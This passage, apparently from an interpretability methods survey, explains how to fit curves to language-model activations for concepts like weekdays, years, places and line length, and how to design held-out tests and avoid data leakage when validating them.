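A researcher who doesn't know which shape to expect can fit several and compare them. Tiblias and colleagues, in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, offer a general procedure for this, which they abbreviate to SMDS. It describes each shape by the distances it implies between labels. If y is the date as a fraction of the year and δ is the difference between two dates, the distance for a circle is the straight line between two points on its edge:

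d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

This gives 2, the full diameter, for dates half a year apart, and nearly 0 for 1 January and 31 December. The other six distance functions describe a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a second kind of circle in which distance is the number of steps round the ring, and clusters in which every two different labels are equally far apart.

First, classical multi-dimensional scaling turns the table of ideal distances into ideal points. Then a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, finds the projection W that sends the activations closest to those points. Tiblias and colleagues use three dimensions, the fewest that can hold all their shapes. For a circle, the method is nearly the same as the circular probe of Engels and colleagues. SMDS is therefore an inverse map, from activations to ideal points, and its score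 doesn't measure the parts of the activation outside the projection.

The score is the normalised stress on samples that the regression didn't use:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

with both sums over pairs of samples. Zero is a perfect match. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better.

They applied this to prompts about three people, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a question that requires comparing the dates. Other sets used durations, times of day, and notable events of the twentieth century that stand in for their dates. These are the scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the drop that followed when they shuffled the labels in a separate control:

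| Concept | Best shape | Second best | Drop after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | circle, 2.27 | step-counting circle, 2.21 | 0.93 |
| Durations | logarithmic line, 2.94 | logarithmic semicircle, 2.35 | 2.49 |
| Times of day | circle, 1.21 | step-counting circle, 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Notable events | semicircle, 1.99 | logarithmic semicircle, 1.92 | 1.25 |

Dates, durations and times of day each had the same best-scoring shape in all seven models compared. For notable events, the semicircle scored best in the four instruction-tuned models, while a full circle scored slightly higher in the base versions of Llama and Gemma, where every shape scored poorly.

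Tiblias and colleagues note that different shapes often score close together, and the gap between first and second is small for dates and notable events. To separate the shapes, they repeated a ten-fold cross-validation five times. They then used a Friedman test to check whether some shapes rank consistically higher than others, and a Nemenyi test to find which pairs differ. For most concepts, the top shape still did not differ significantly from those ranked second to fourth. The top shape was significantly better than the rest for nearly every concept only after 500 rounds of resampling the data. This shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts, but resampling adds no new data, and with enough rounds even a tiny difference becomes significant.

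The results for durations and times of day need more caution than the others in the table. The duration labels are themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, from days to weeks to months to years, and Tiblias and colleagues say the logarithmic line may be a product of their dataset. For times of day, the circle's winning score of 1.21 is hardly better than a shapeless cloud would get. Distances between points vary less on a circle than on a line, so such a cloud matches a circle better. For evenly spread labels, a round cloud in three dimensions, scaled as well as possible, would score about 1.16 against the circle and 0.83 against the line. Tiblias and colleagues also found no well-organised shape for times of day at the end of the prompt, although they found a clear circle at the time expression itself.

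The cross-validation in SMDS holds out prompts rather than concept values. The durations come from a fixed list of a few dozen expressions, so nearly all of them appear in every fit. If 450 activations are spread evenly over the year, about three in ten test dates will be missing from the fit, but each will have close neighbours in it. SMDS is useful for choosing a shape, but the shape still has to be tested on held-out values.

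### Starting point, direction and stretching

Even a perfect circle doesn't determine a unique angle for each day. A researcher can add the same angle δ to every day and keep the same curve by replacing a with a cos δ − b sin δ and b with a sin δ + b cos δ. Reversing the direction of the angle only changes the sign of b. Similarly, choosing a different zero or unit for t changes c or a but not the line. Karkada and colleagues rely on this when they place all their coordinates between −1 and 1. Shifting or flipping the coordinates leaves the distances between words unchanged, and rescaling them only changes the formula that links distance to counts.

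In a regression on labels, the labels fix the coordinate's zero point and direction, for example by placing Monday at zero and Tuesday next. If the coordinate comes from the activations alone, such as the angle in a PCA plot, the researcher has to rotate the plot, and perhaps flip it, to match the calendar. Including the held-out day in that match hides part of its error. Suppose Wednesday is held out and is 21 degrees out of place, while the other days are exact. Matching all seven days by their average error rotates the plot by 3 degrees and leaves Wednesday only 18 degrees out, whereas matching the other six leaves the full 21 degrees.

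Stretching the coordinate can weaken the test much more. If its rate of change can vary freely along the curve, any point between Tuesday and Thursday can count as 103 degrees, so Wednesday passes if it lies on the curve between them. The researcher therefore has to fix the spacing before looking at Wednesday, either by assuming equal steps or by estimating the parameter of a simple rule, such as the exponent β, from the other values. The same goes for the choice between a circle and a semicircle, or between an even and a logarithmic line. When each value is held out in turn, the researcher has to repeat these choices every time, and they may differ.

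## Fitting a curve whose shape is learned from the data

A researcher can also choose only the type of coordinate, such as an angle or a year, and let the activations determine the shape of the curve. Such a curve can follow bends that a circle or line would miss, but it can also follow noise, so these methods need a rule for how much the curve may bend.

### A spline through every centroid

A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join without sudden changes in slope or curvature. Among all smooth curves through the same points at the same coordinates, it has the smallest total squared second derivative, which roughly means it bends as little as possible. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a periodic spline, which closes into a smooth loop, to their centroids for days and for months. They used a natural spline, which has two ends and no curvature at either, for letters and ages.

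Each centroid needs a coordinate before the fit can begin. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues used the value's place in the order. For days and months, they used the angle of each centroid in the plane of the first two principal components, so the spacing came from the activations instead of the calendar. Computing this angle requires the centroid, which is what the curve has to predict for a held-out day, so if Wednesday is held out, its angle has to come from the calendar.

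The method extends to two coordinates with a thin-plate spline, which is a surface that bends as little as possible. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder, and gave the model sequences of 2,048 words generated by random walks between neighbouring points. They fitted a surface to the words' centroids, using each word's position on the grid or cylinder as its coordinates. To close the surface around the cylinder, they copied every centroid one full turn ahead and one full turn behind.

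All these splines pass through every centroid, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape, and any noise in a centroid bends the curve. Noise matters most for letters, because the questions ask for the letter one or two places after a given one, so each centroid is the mean of at most two activations. Each centroid for days is the mean of seven activations, and each centroid for ages is the mean of about ten.

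Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a spline to the model's output probabilities for the same questions and compared distances along the two curves. The correlation was 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve much less well, with a correlation of 0.36 for ages.

For letters and ages, however, the high correlation is weak evidence of a shared shape. Suppose the centroids for ages were random points in a space of many dimensions. Any two of them would be about equally far apart, so a curve joining them in order of age would grow by about the same length at every step, and distance along it would be nearly proportional to the difference in age. The same would be true of a curve through random outputs, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly.

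The spline can be wrong about a value only if that value was left out of the fit. With Wednesday left out and the other days at their calendar angles, the periodic spline predicts Wednesday as a weighted sum of the other days, with weights of 0.74 each for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.31 each for Monday and Friday, and 0.06 each for Saturday and Sunday. It gives the nearest days more weight than the circle fit does, and if the days lie on a perfect circle, its prediction falls inside the circle by about 5% of the radius.

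### The Manifold Probe

A spline through centroids works when each value has several prompts. It doesn't suit release dates, since a date such as 1975.8 may belong to only one song. Modell's Manifold Probe fits a smooth curve to individual activations instead.

The method starts from the additive model, x = φ(z) + η. If the curve φ lies in a space of d dimensions, then

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

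where the u's are fixed vectors in activation space and the f's are ordinary functions of the concept value. For a circle, there are two functions, a cosine and a sine, and the vectors are a and b, up to scale. (Modell calls the functions features, but they have nothing to do with SAE features.) Someone who fits a circle chooses the functions in advance, whereas the Manifold Probe estimates them from the data.

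It does so by looking for functions of the year that a linear function of the activation can predict. For each one, it minimises

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫f″(z)² dz

where the sum runs over the works in the training set. The first term is the prediction error, the second penalises large weights, and the third penalises roughness. An ordinary linear probe for the year would fix f(z) = z and adjust only w and b. Here f can change too, so the method needs a condition to rule out the useless solution in which f and w are both zero. Modell requires f to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 over the training works. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

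For any fixed w, without the roughness penalty, the best value for f at 1975 is the average of w·x + b over all works from 1975. If η is independent of the year, this average equals w·φ(1975) plus a constant, so f shows how the curve's position along the direction w changes with the year. Several predictable functions, each for a different direction, together determine the curve's shape, up to a stretch or shear.

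Modell builds f from B-splines, which are small overlapping bumps. They have 280 knots over seventy years, or about one every three months, so without a roughness penalty f could follow the peculiarities of individual songs. The penalty uses the squared second derivative, which is zero for a straight line and grows quickly with the number of bends. Doubling the number of cycles in a wave multiplies the penalty by sixteen. If λ_f is very large, f becomes a straight line and the method becomes an ordinary linear probe for the year.

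For given penalties, the problem has an exact solution. A candidate f is a list of coefficients, one for each bump. Ridge regression gives the best w for that list, and substituting this w into the cost makes the cost a quadratic function of the coefficients. The requirement that f have a mean square of 1 is also quadratic. Minimising one quadratic while holding another fixed is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve directly. The solution with the smallest eigenvalue has the lowest cost, and each subsequent one has the lowest cost among functions uncorrelated with those before it.

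In practice, Modell alternates between two regressions, one that fits w with f fixed and one that smooths the predictions into a new f with w fixed. Under mild conditions, the alternation converges to the eigenvalue solution. Alternating also lets Modell set the penalties separately for each function at every step, using restricted maximum likelihood, a standard statistical criterion.

These steps give the functions, but not where the curve lies in activation space. A second regression, from each function to the activations, supplies the vectors:

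û_k = (1/n) Σ f̂_k(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

Each û_k is an average of the activations, measured from their mean x̄ and weighted by f̂_k. The forward map is x̄ + Σ û_k f̂_k(z). The inverse map replaces each f̂_k(z) with w_k·x + b_k, its prediction from the activation x. The result is a point in the curve's subspace.

The vectors w_k and û_k usually point in different directions. Suppose that later years move activations along a direction that also separates songs from films. The regression will tilt w_k away from that direction, because the difference between songs and films would add noise to the prediction. The vector û_k will still include it, because activations move along it as the year changes.

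The second regression depends heavily on the assumption that η is independent of the year, which is doubtful for real works. Rap songs, for example, are absent from the early decades. If activations differ by genre, û_k will include part of that difference, and the fitted curve will partly reflect changes in genre over time. A researcher can't vary the genre and release year of real songs independently, as they can the names and days in a template about weekdays.

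### Release years and places

Modell tested the method on his collection of songs, films and books, released between 1950 and 2020, and on 17,381 places in the United States, with latitude and longitude as coordinates. He ran Llama 2-7b on a short string for each item, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" or "Lake of the Ozarks", and fitted to the activations at the last token. He fitted on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

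The test score is R², where 0 means a prediction no better than the function's mean. At layer 16, Modell rotated the first five functions of the year so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and their test R² values were 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34. Rotation changes the individual scores but leaves their average about the same, so the original five should also average about 0.39. The activations therefore contain real but imprecise information about the bends of the curve.

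At every layer, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself, and its R² was nearly as high as an ordinary linear probe's. The extra functions therefore describe the shape of the curve without improving the estimate of the year. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. After rotation, many of the 32 functions identified individual states.

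The works and places in the test set are new, but their years and locations match or are close to ones in the training set. If the roughly 8,700 training places were scattered at random over the mainland, a test place would typically be within about 15 km of one. The R² also measures only how well w_k·x + b_k predicts f_k(z), so it would be the same even if the second regression had put the curve in the wrong part of activation space. It therefore can't show that the forward map is right.

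A steering experiment gives some evidence about the vectors û_k. Modell took 1,400 test works, 200 from each decade, and asked the model to complete a prompt about each work's release date. For each target year z, he added 100 × φ̂(z), measured from the curve's centre, to the activation at the last token of the title. He then measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. The effect was largest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and disappeared by layer 20.

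This experiment supports the curve's directions, which differ from year to year, more than its exact position. In the additive model, changing a work's year from 1975 to 1995 means adding φ̂(1995) − φ̂(1975), with no multiplier. The experiment instead adds 100 times φ̂(1995), which moves the activation far beyond the fitted curve.

A researcher could test the Manifold Probe harder, with little change to the method, by leaving several years out of training, adding x̄ to the resulting curve, and comparing it with the centroids of the missing years. The probe's functions have a value for every year, including years with no training works, where the roughness penalty determines their shape. Across a gap, each function follows a smooth cubic arc, and beyond the last year with data it continues as a nearly straight line.

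However, the method needs a lot of data. Modell warns that it might take tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models, and suggests first reducing the activations with PCA when fewer are available. The method also adds little for weekdays, because six functions are enough to match any arrangement of the seven centroids.

### One linear probe for each value

Another way to avoid choosing a shape is to train a separate linear probe for each value and then look for a pattern among the probes. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method as linear field probing. A linear field probe assigns a vector Ψ(z) to each concept value z, whereas an ordinary probe is a single vector. The score for z is the dot product of Ψ(z) with the activation. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of these vectors determines which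 functions of z a linear readout can represent.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, applied the idea to a concept that the prompt never names, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution, such as "533,460,689,432". They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Activations for different means formed a smooth, curved path.

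The probes came from a single classifier with nine outputs, one for each mean. On the 20% of activations kept for testing, its accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, compared with a chance accuracy of 0.11. Probes for similar means pointed in similar directions. A probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 also worked on nearby pairs but did worse on pairs further away, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature.

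Sarfati and colleagues then tried to construct the probe for one mean from its neighbours. In the simplest method, they average the vectors for 300 and 400 to get one for 350, and compare the result with the trained probe by cosine similarity. They also describe interpolation along a sphere, interpolation with the matrix of similarities between probes, and a spectral method. At a midpoint, interpolating along the sphere gives the same direction as averaging. Without regularisation, interpolating with the similarity matrix does too, because the matrix and its inverse cancel.

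For probes of length one, the cosine between the average and the trained probe is

2s / √(2 + 2t)

where s is the mean similarity of the middle probe to its two neighbours and t is the similarity of the neighbours to each other. If s = 0.8 and t = 0.5, the cosine is 0.92. If s = 0.3 and t = 0, it is 0.42. Both are far above what chance would give in 2,048 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Beating chance is therefore easy, and the size of the cosine matters.

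An independent researcher repeated the experiment in 2026 and found that the interpolated vectors were much less similar to the trained ones than Sarfati and colleagues had reported. The accuracy of the probes matched the published result, and the probes again varied smoothly with the mean. Running the released code from start to finish gave the same low similarity, as did trying different ways to train and interpolate the probes. The replication therefore supports the claim that neighbouring probes are related, but not the claim that interpolation accurately recovers a missing probe.

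The same replication also raised doubts about Sarfati and colleagues' finding that the number of dimensions occupied by the probes rose through the network and fell at the last layer. The fall disappeared when the replicator trained the probes with a different optimiser, so the training method at least partly caused it.

Even an accurate interpolation would not have been a strict test on an unseen value. The classifier had learned to separate 300 and 400 from 350, so activations for 350 had already shaped the probes for 300 and 400. A stricter test would remove all lists with mean 350 before training, though it would still test only the inverse map.

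Sarfati and colleagues tested the forward map on unseen combinations of values, and its predictions did not match the actual centroids. They fitted one spline to centroids with different means and a standard deviation of 100, and another to centroids with a mean of 500 and different standard deviations. To predict the centroid for any other pair, they started from the centroid for (500, 100) and added the change along each spline. In the replication, the predictions were good near the starting point and worse towards the corners of the grid. The mean and the standard deviation therefore do not make separate additive contributions in this model, so fitting both splines accurately is not enough to predict the centroids for other pairs.

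### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a coordinate with many more values, the number of characters in the current line. A model needs some record of this number to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability by the third line.

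Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations at each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among these centroids, which formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. They traced the curve through the centroids in order of character count, which can be computed exactly from the text, and did not fit a formula to it.

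Gurnee and colleagues also described the same curve using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. The crosscoder had 10 million features. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges. For most counts, two features were active, so their relative strengths show where the count lies between the two. Activations rebuilt from these ten features closely followed the curve through all 150 centroids, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

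To read a count from a new activation, one can project it into the six-dimensional subspace and find the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the projection as the model's confidence in the count. They also trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was 5 characters. A single linear regression did about as well, with an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to an error of roughly 4 or 5 characters over this range. The evidence for a curve therefore comes from where the centroids lie rather than from the accuracy of the readout.

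The curve may ripple because the model represents many counts in few dimensions. A model might need each count's activation to be similar to those for nearby counts and unrelated to those for distant ones, which is easy with 150 dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues compressed such an arrangement into five, the similarity between two points fell below zero and then rose again as the points got farther apart along the curve, and the curve rippled. They found the same pattern in the model's centroids, probes and features. Too strong a smoothing penalty would remove these ripples, although they are part of the representation.

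To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the end of a 42-character line by subtracting the original count's centroid from the activation and adding another count's centroid. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the subspace had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break.

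These experiments used centroids for all 150 counts, so they did not test whether the curve predicts held-out centroids. Leaving out a single count would be an easy test, because the nearest remaining counts are only one character away. Leaving out a run of 20 or more counts, about the range of one feature, would test whether the curve can predict a bend that was absent from the data used to fit it.

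Choosing the coordinate was difficult. Before they examined the features, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, and made little progress. Predicting these line breaks is a common enough task to study in small open models. They cite earlier work by Michaud and colleagues that found it to be a distinct skill in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. That result concerns the model's predictions and doesn't show that its activations form the same curve.

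### Coordinates found without labels

In most of these methods, the researcher supplies the coordinate and fits the curve to it. A researcher can instead fit a curve to unlabelled activations, measure each activation's position along it, and then compare the positions with the concept values. Wurgaft and colleagues got the angles they used for days and months from the activations in this way, although the centroids required labels.

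A principal curve is a smooth curve on which every point is the mean of the data closest to it. The usual procedure starts with a straight line along the first principal component and assigns each activation to the nearest point on the line. It then moves each part of the line towards the mean of the activations assigned there, smooths the result, and repeats. A poor starting line can lead to a poor curve, especially if the data form a loop.

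Topological methods suit loops better. They link nearby activations into a network and search for a loop that persists as the maximum link length increases. They then assign each activation an angle so that linked activations have similar angles. Neuroscientists have used related methods on recordings of head-direction cells, each of which is most active when an animal faces a particular way. They fit a closed spline to the cells' combined activity without using the animal's direction, then compare position along the spline with that direction.

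A coordinate found without labels is stronger evidence that the activations contain the order of the values. Modell and colleagues measured distance along GPT-2's curve of years using a graph of neighbouring activations, and the labels did not force the resulting order to be chronological. Wurgaft and colleagues put the letters in alphabetical order before fitting their spline, so the order of the letters along it is not evidence that the activations contain that order. Twelve months can be arranged around a ring in almost 20 million orders, so a method that finds the calendar order without labels is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

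This advantage depends on the concept being the main source of variation in the data. In the web text that Gupta and colleagues studied, most of the scatter for any one day came from the rest of the excerpt, so a curve fitted to the raw activations could easily follow topic or style. Restricting the data to a feature group or to matched prompts helps, but it requires the researcher to use knowledge of the concept to choose the data.

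A coordinate from labels is usually more useful for predicting a held-out value such as Wednesday, because a curve fitted without labels gives Wednesday no angle until the researcher has matched the curve to the calendar using the other six days.

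## Choosing what to hold out: prompts, single values, blocks or the ends of the range

A researcher can hold out prompts, templates, single values, blocks of neighbouring values or the ends of the range. The tests get harder and rule out more rival explanations roughly in that order. The order isn't strict, since predicting 1999 from the years up to 1998 is easier than filling a thirty-year gap.

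### New prompts and new templates

The easiest split sets aside some prompts but keeps every concept value in the fit. For weekdays, the researcher fits the curve to some of the sentences for each day and tests it on the rest. Passing this test shows that the centroids don't depend on a few odd sentences. However, a lookup table that stores one centroid per day in no order would also pass, as would a curve that visits the seven centroids alphabetically.

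A somewhat harder split holds out every prompt with a particular wording to test whether the geometry depends on the wording, which requires prompts from several templates. Bhalla and colleagues could not run this test with their 199 prompts about years, because all of them put the year after "The date is".

The type of item is a similar source of variation for named places and works. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict an item's location or date from Llama-2's activation at the last token of its name. They then left whole types out of the training data, such as all the books. They measured the result by proximity error, the share of items whose predictions fall closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

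In the largest model, Llama-2-70b, leaving out a type raised the error from 0.113 to 0.147 for places around the world and from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. For the songs, films and books, the rank correlation stayed high, so the model's ordering of the works carried over to the new type, although the predicted dates were off. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this is because the types are unevenly distributed over time.

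The lookup table also survives this split, as long as the new wording doesn't move the centroids.

### One missing value

The lookup table fails on a held-out Wednesday because it has no entry for it. A curve in the wrong order will usually fail too. A rule that uses only neighbouring values can still pass. For weekdays the rule has to be fairly good, since the neighbours are 51 degrees away on either side. But even a crude rule can pass for years, because the average of the 1953 and 1955 centroids will probably be close to the 1954 centroid whatever the shape of the whole curve. Closely spaced values therefore need to be held out in blocks. Kantamneni and Tegmark held out a random fifth of the numbers when they fitted their helix, so their test had the same weakness.

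Holding out named values such as Wednesday also can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate states equally spaced around a circle. The separate states would pass the test even if the model never used the arcs between them.

### A block of neighbouring values

A researcher can remove a whole block of values, such as the 1950s or the numbers from 40 to 49. Values in the middle of the block are then several steps from the nearest remaining ones, and the fit must predict them from the shape it learned elsewhere. Simple averaging of neighbours fails this test, as does any set of features that each cover a range narrower than the block.

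The held-out block has to be continuous in the coordinate under test. Leaving out 40 to 49 makes a gap in the size of the number, but every last digit still appears in the fit, so the helix's circle for last digits has no gap. To test that circle, the researcher should leave out all numbers ending in 3, 4 or 5, for example.

There are too few days of the week for this kind of test. If Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are missing, only four centroids remain for fitting the plain circle's three coefficients per dimension. The prediction for Wednesday then gives Monday and Friday a weight of 1.40 each, and Saturday and Sunday −0.90 each. If the centroids have independent errors of equal size, these large weights make the prediction's error 2.4 times that of a single centroid, compared with 0.87 times when only Wednesday is missing. The fit could easily fail the test even if the days lie on a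 perfect circle.

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark ran block tests on places and dates to test a rival explanation for why probes succeed. A model might have a separate feature for each country and no map. A linear probe could still predict latitude well by giving each country's feature a weight equal to that country's latitude, so the map would be in the probe, not the model. But if the researcher leaves out every place in France, the probe cannot learn the weight for France.

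They left out one block at a time, trained on the rest, and compared the error for the items in the missing block with the error for the same kind of items when the block was in the fit. These are the results for Llama-2-70b. The last column shows how much of the probe's advantage over chance disappeared:

| Items | Block | Error, block included | Error, block left out | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
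| Places worldwide | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| Places in the United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

The comparison within each block matters because some blocks are harder to predict than others. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best R² achievable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the drop mostly reflected the data. Similarly, a high error for a held-out decade is hard to interpret without the error for that decade when it was included in the fit.

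Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe generally put a held-out country or state in the right direction but at the wrong location. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They noted that a hierarchy of membership features could still explain the results if its boundaries don't follow countries or decades. For example, a feature for western Europe would let the probe place France roughly correctly without any French places in the fit.

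The results for dates look much better than those for places, but the test was also easier. If the predicted release dates were spread evenly over the seventy years, an error of 0.122 would mean that the probe missed by about four years on average. A model that represented only the neighbouring decades, and assigned each work from a missing decade to the nearer end of that decade, would miss by 2.5 years on average if it had no other source of error. A decade is therefore too short a gap to separate the two explanations, and leaving out twenty or thirty years would be more informative.

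All of these test the inverse map, so they don't show whether a fitted curve passes near the activations for the missing places or dates.

### Beyond the ends of the range

The hardest split holds out values outside the fitted range, such as the 1990s when the curve is fitted on 1900 to 1979. The fitted data lie on only one side of these values, so the formula has to predict both the direction of the curve and the spacing along it.

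Holding out the end of the range is a good way to tell spacing rules apart. For GPT-2's years, the two candidates were even spacing and log(2019 − year). Between 1900 and 1979, the fitted range, their positions never differ by more than 13% of the range's length. By 1999 they differ by 38%, because even spacing puts that year a quarter of the fitted length past 1979 and logarithmic spacing puts it almost two-thirds past.

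Passing this test is strong evidence for the formula, although another formula could agree with it over the tested range. Failing is weaker evidence against the coordinate. For example, GPT-J's number activations jump at 100, so a helix fitted on 0 to 99 would probably miss 120 even though it is useful below 100. A natural spline continues in a straight line past its last point, and there is no particular reason to expect the activations to do the same.

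Cyclic concepts such as the days of the week have no ends, so fitting a circle to Monday through Thursday and predicting the other three days is a block test with a gap of three days.

When a researcher leaves out each decade in turn, the first and last decades test extrapolation and the others test interpolation. Averaging the results hides this difference, so it is better to report the ends separately.

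### Withheld weekdays in a steering benchmark

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) present *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that locate a concept with many values in a model's activations. They used the method of Wurgaft and colleagues to fit a periodic spline to the weekday centroids, once with all seven days and once after withholding "selected days". They don't state how many days they withheld.

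The activations came from the token just before the day in sentences such as "The day immediately following the weekend in many calendars is". To test a spline, they picked random points along it and mixed each point into the model's activation while the model answered an unrelated instruction. Another language model then graded the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned a day, whether they were fluent and whether they followed the instruction. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measured how evenly the answers covered the different days. The MAXBENCH score is the harmonic mean of the four:

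| Model | Spline, all days | Spline, some days withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.73 | 1.64 |

The drops are small, and for Llama the drop is well within the variation between runs. But they are weak evidence about whether the spline predicted the missing days, because the score is computed from the model's output text and involves no distances between activations. A mention of any day also counts, even when the model is steered to where Wednesday should be.

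The score barely falls even if a withheld day never appears in the answers. Suppose every answer is perfect, but the answers mention six days equally often and never the seventh. If seven evenly used days count as full coverage, the coverage score is 2 × log 6 / log 7, or 1.84, and the overall score falls from 2.00 to 1.96. With two days absent, the overall score is 1.90. The observed drops of 0.02 to 0.09 could therefore come from a spline that recovers the withheld days or from one that misses them completely.

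A good score does not require a curve. On Llama, flat subspaces that contain no ordering of the days scored between 1.75 and 1.81, higher than either spline.

Appapogu and colleagues also counted how often steering produced instances that were absent from the fitting data, for animals, countries, plants and vehicles. With Gemma-3-1B, the best methods produced about 70 unseen animals in 150 answers. This is a weaker test than holding out values. It shows that the fitted region isn't limited to the animals used to find it, but the fit doesn't predict which animal should appear at which point. A model pushed towards the topic of animals may also name new ones by itself. Steering with a single direction, which can't represent differences between animals in any detail, still produced 41 unseen animals.

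### Leaks that undo a value hold-out

Removing Wednesday from the final regression is not enough if Wednesday has already influenced an earlier step. These are the usual ways this happens:

| Step | How the value leaks in | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | The researcher picks features that separate all seven days | Select again without any prompts for the value |
| PCA | The components come from prompts for every value | Compute them without the value, and measure error in the full activation space |
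| Centring | The mean includes the value | Take the mean over the other values |
| Layer choice | The researcher keeps the layer with the smallest error on the value | Choose the layer using the other values only |
| Smoothing penalty | The researcher tunes the penalty on the value | Tune it on gaps of the same kind among the other values |
| Earlier training | A classifier, SAE or learned projection trained on the value | Train it again without the value, or claim less |

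To keep each test case out of feature selection, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) removes that case, ranks all concepts by how strongly they separate the remaining cases, and keeps the top twenty. Removing single cases isn't enough when holding out a value such as Wednesday, because one remaining Wednesday prompt can bring in a Wednesday feature.

PCA can leak information about the held-out value, and the leak is easy to miss because PCA uses no labels. Wurgaft and colleagues computed their 64 components from all the prompts in a task, and Bhalla and colleagues computed theirs from all the activations for a concept. This did no harm because neither group was testing a held-out value, but anyone who reuses their procedure for a hold-out has to compute the components without that value's data. If the held-out value is Wednesday, any part of its centroid outside the span of the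 new components still counts as error, so the researcher has to measure error in the full space.

Centring doesn't change the error of a circle or line regression, because the constant c absorbs the shift. It does affect radii, cosine similarities and any step that scales activations to length one.

Choosing the best-scoring layer can inflate the result considerably. If all 32 layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best one would score about two standard deviations above the average layer by luck. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the bias is smaller, but it always favours the hypothesis. Tiblias and colleagues plot the best-scoring layer for each concept, which is reasonable for showing a shape but would leak test data into the choice of layer if they also used that score as the test.

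Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty using only the training set. They left out one place or work at a time and picked the penalty that gave the best predictions for those left out. This keeps the missing country out of the choice, but it tunes the penalty for predicting places whose own country is in the fit. Leaving out whole countries here too would match the test better. The same applies to Modell's method, where k-fold cross-validation is one way to set the penalties. Using random works as folds favors a curve that follows every year closely, which may not be the best curve for predicting across a ten-year gap.

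If an earlier training stage used the held-out values, the cleanest remedy is to repeat that stage without them. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) does this with a learned matrix that scores how well a word fits a set of examples. For each concept in the test, it uses a version of the matrix trained without any examples from that concept. Retraining an SAE takes much more compute, so most researchers will have to limit their claim instead. The language model's training data included Wednesday, but this isn't a leak, because the question is how the trained model arranges the days.

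### Nested cross-validation

If a researcher can't use Wednesday to choose the layer, the shape or the penalty, the other six days have to do it. Nested cross-validation is the standard way to organise this, with one loop inside another:

1. Set Wednesday aside.
2. Among the other six days, leave out each in turn, fit every candidate to the remaining five, and measure its error on the day left out.
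3. Keep the candidate with the lowest average error over the six days.
4. Fit that candidate to all six days and compare its prediction with the Wednesday centroid, once.
5. Start again with a different day set aside, until every day has been the test.

A candidate is a complete set of choices, such as layer 12 with a plain circle. With 32 layers and two shapes there are 64 candidates, so the inner loop requires 7 × 6 × 64 = 2,688 small regressions, which take very little time. Feature selection and PCA have to run again inside both loops.

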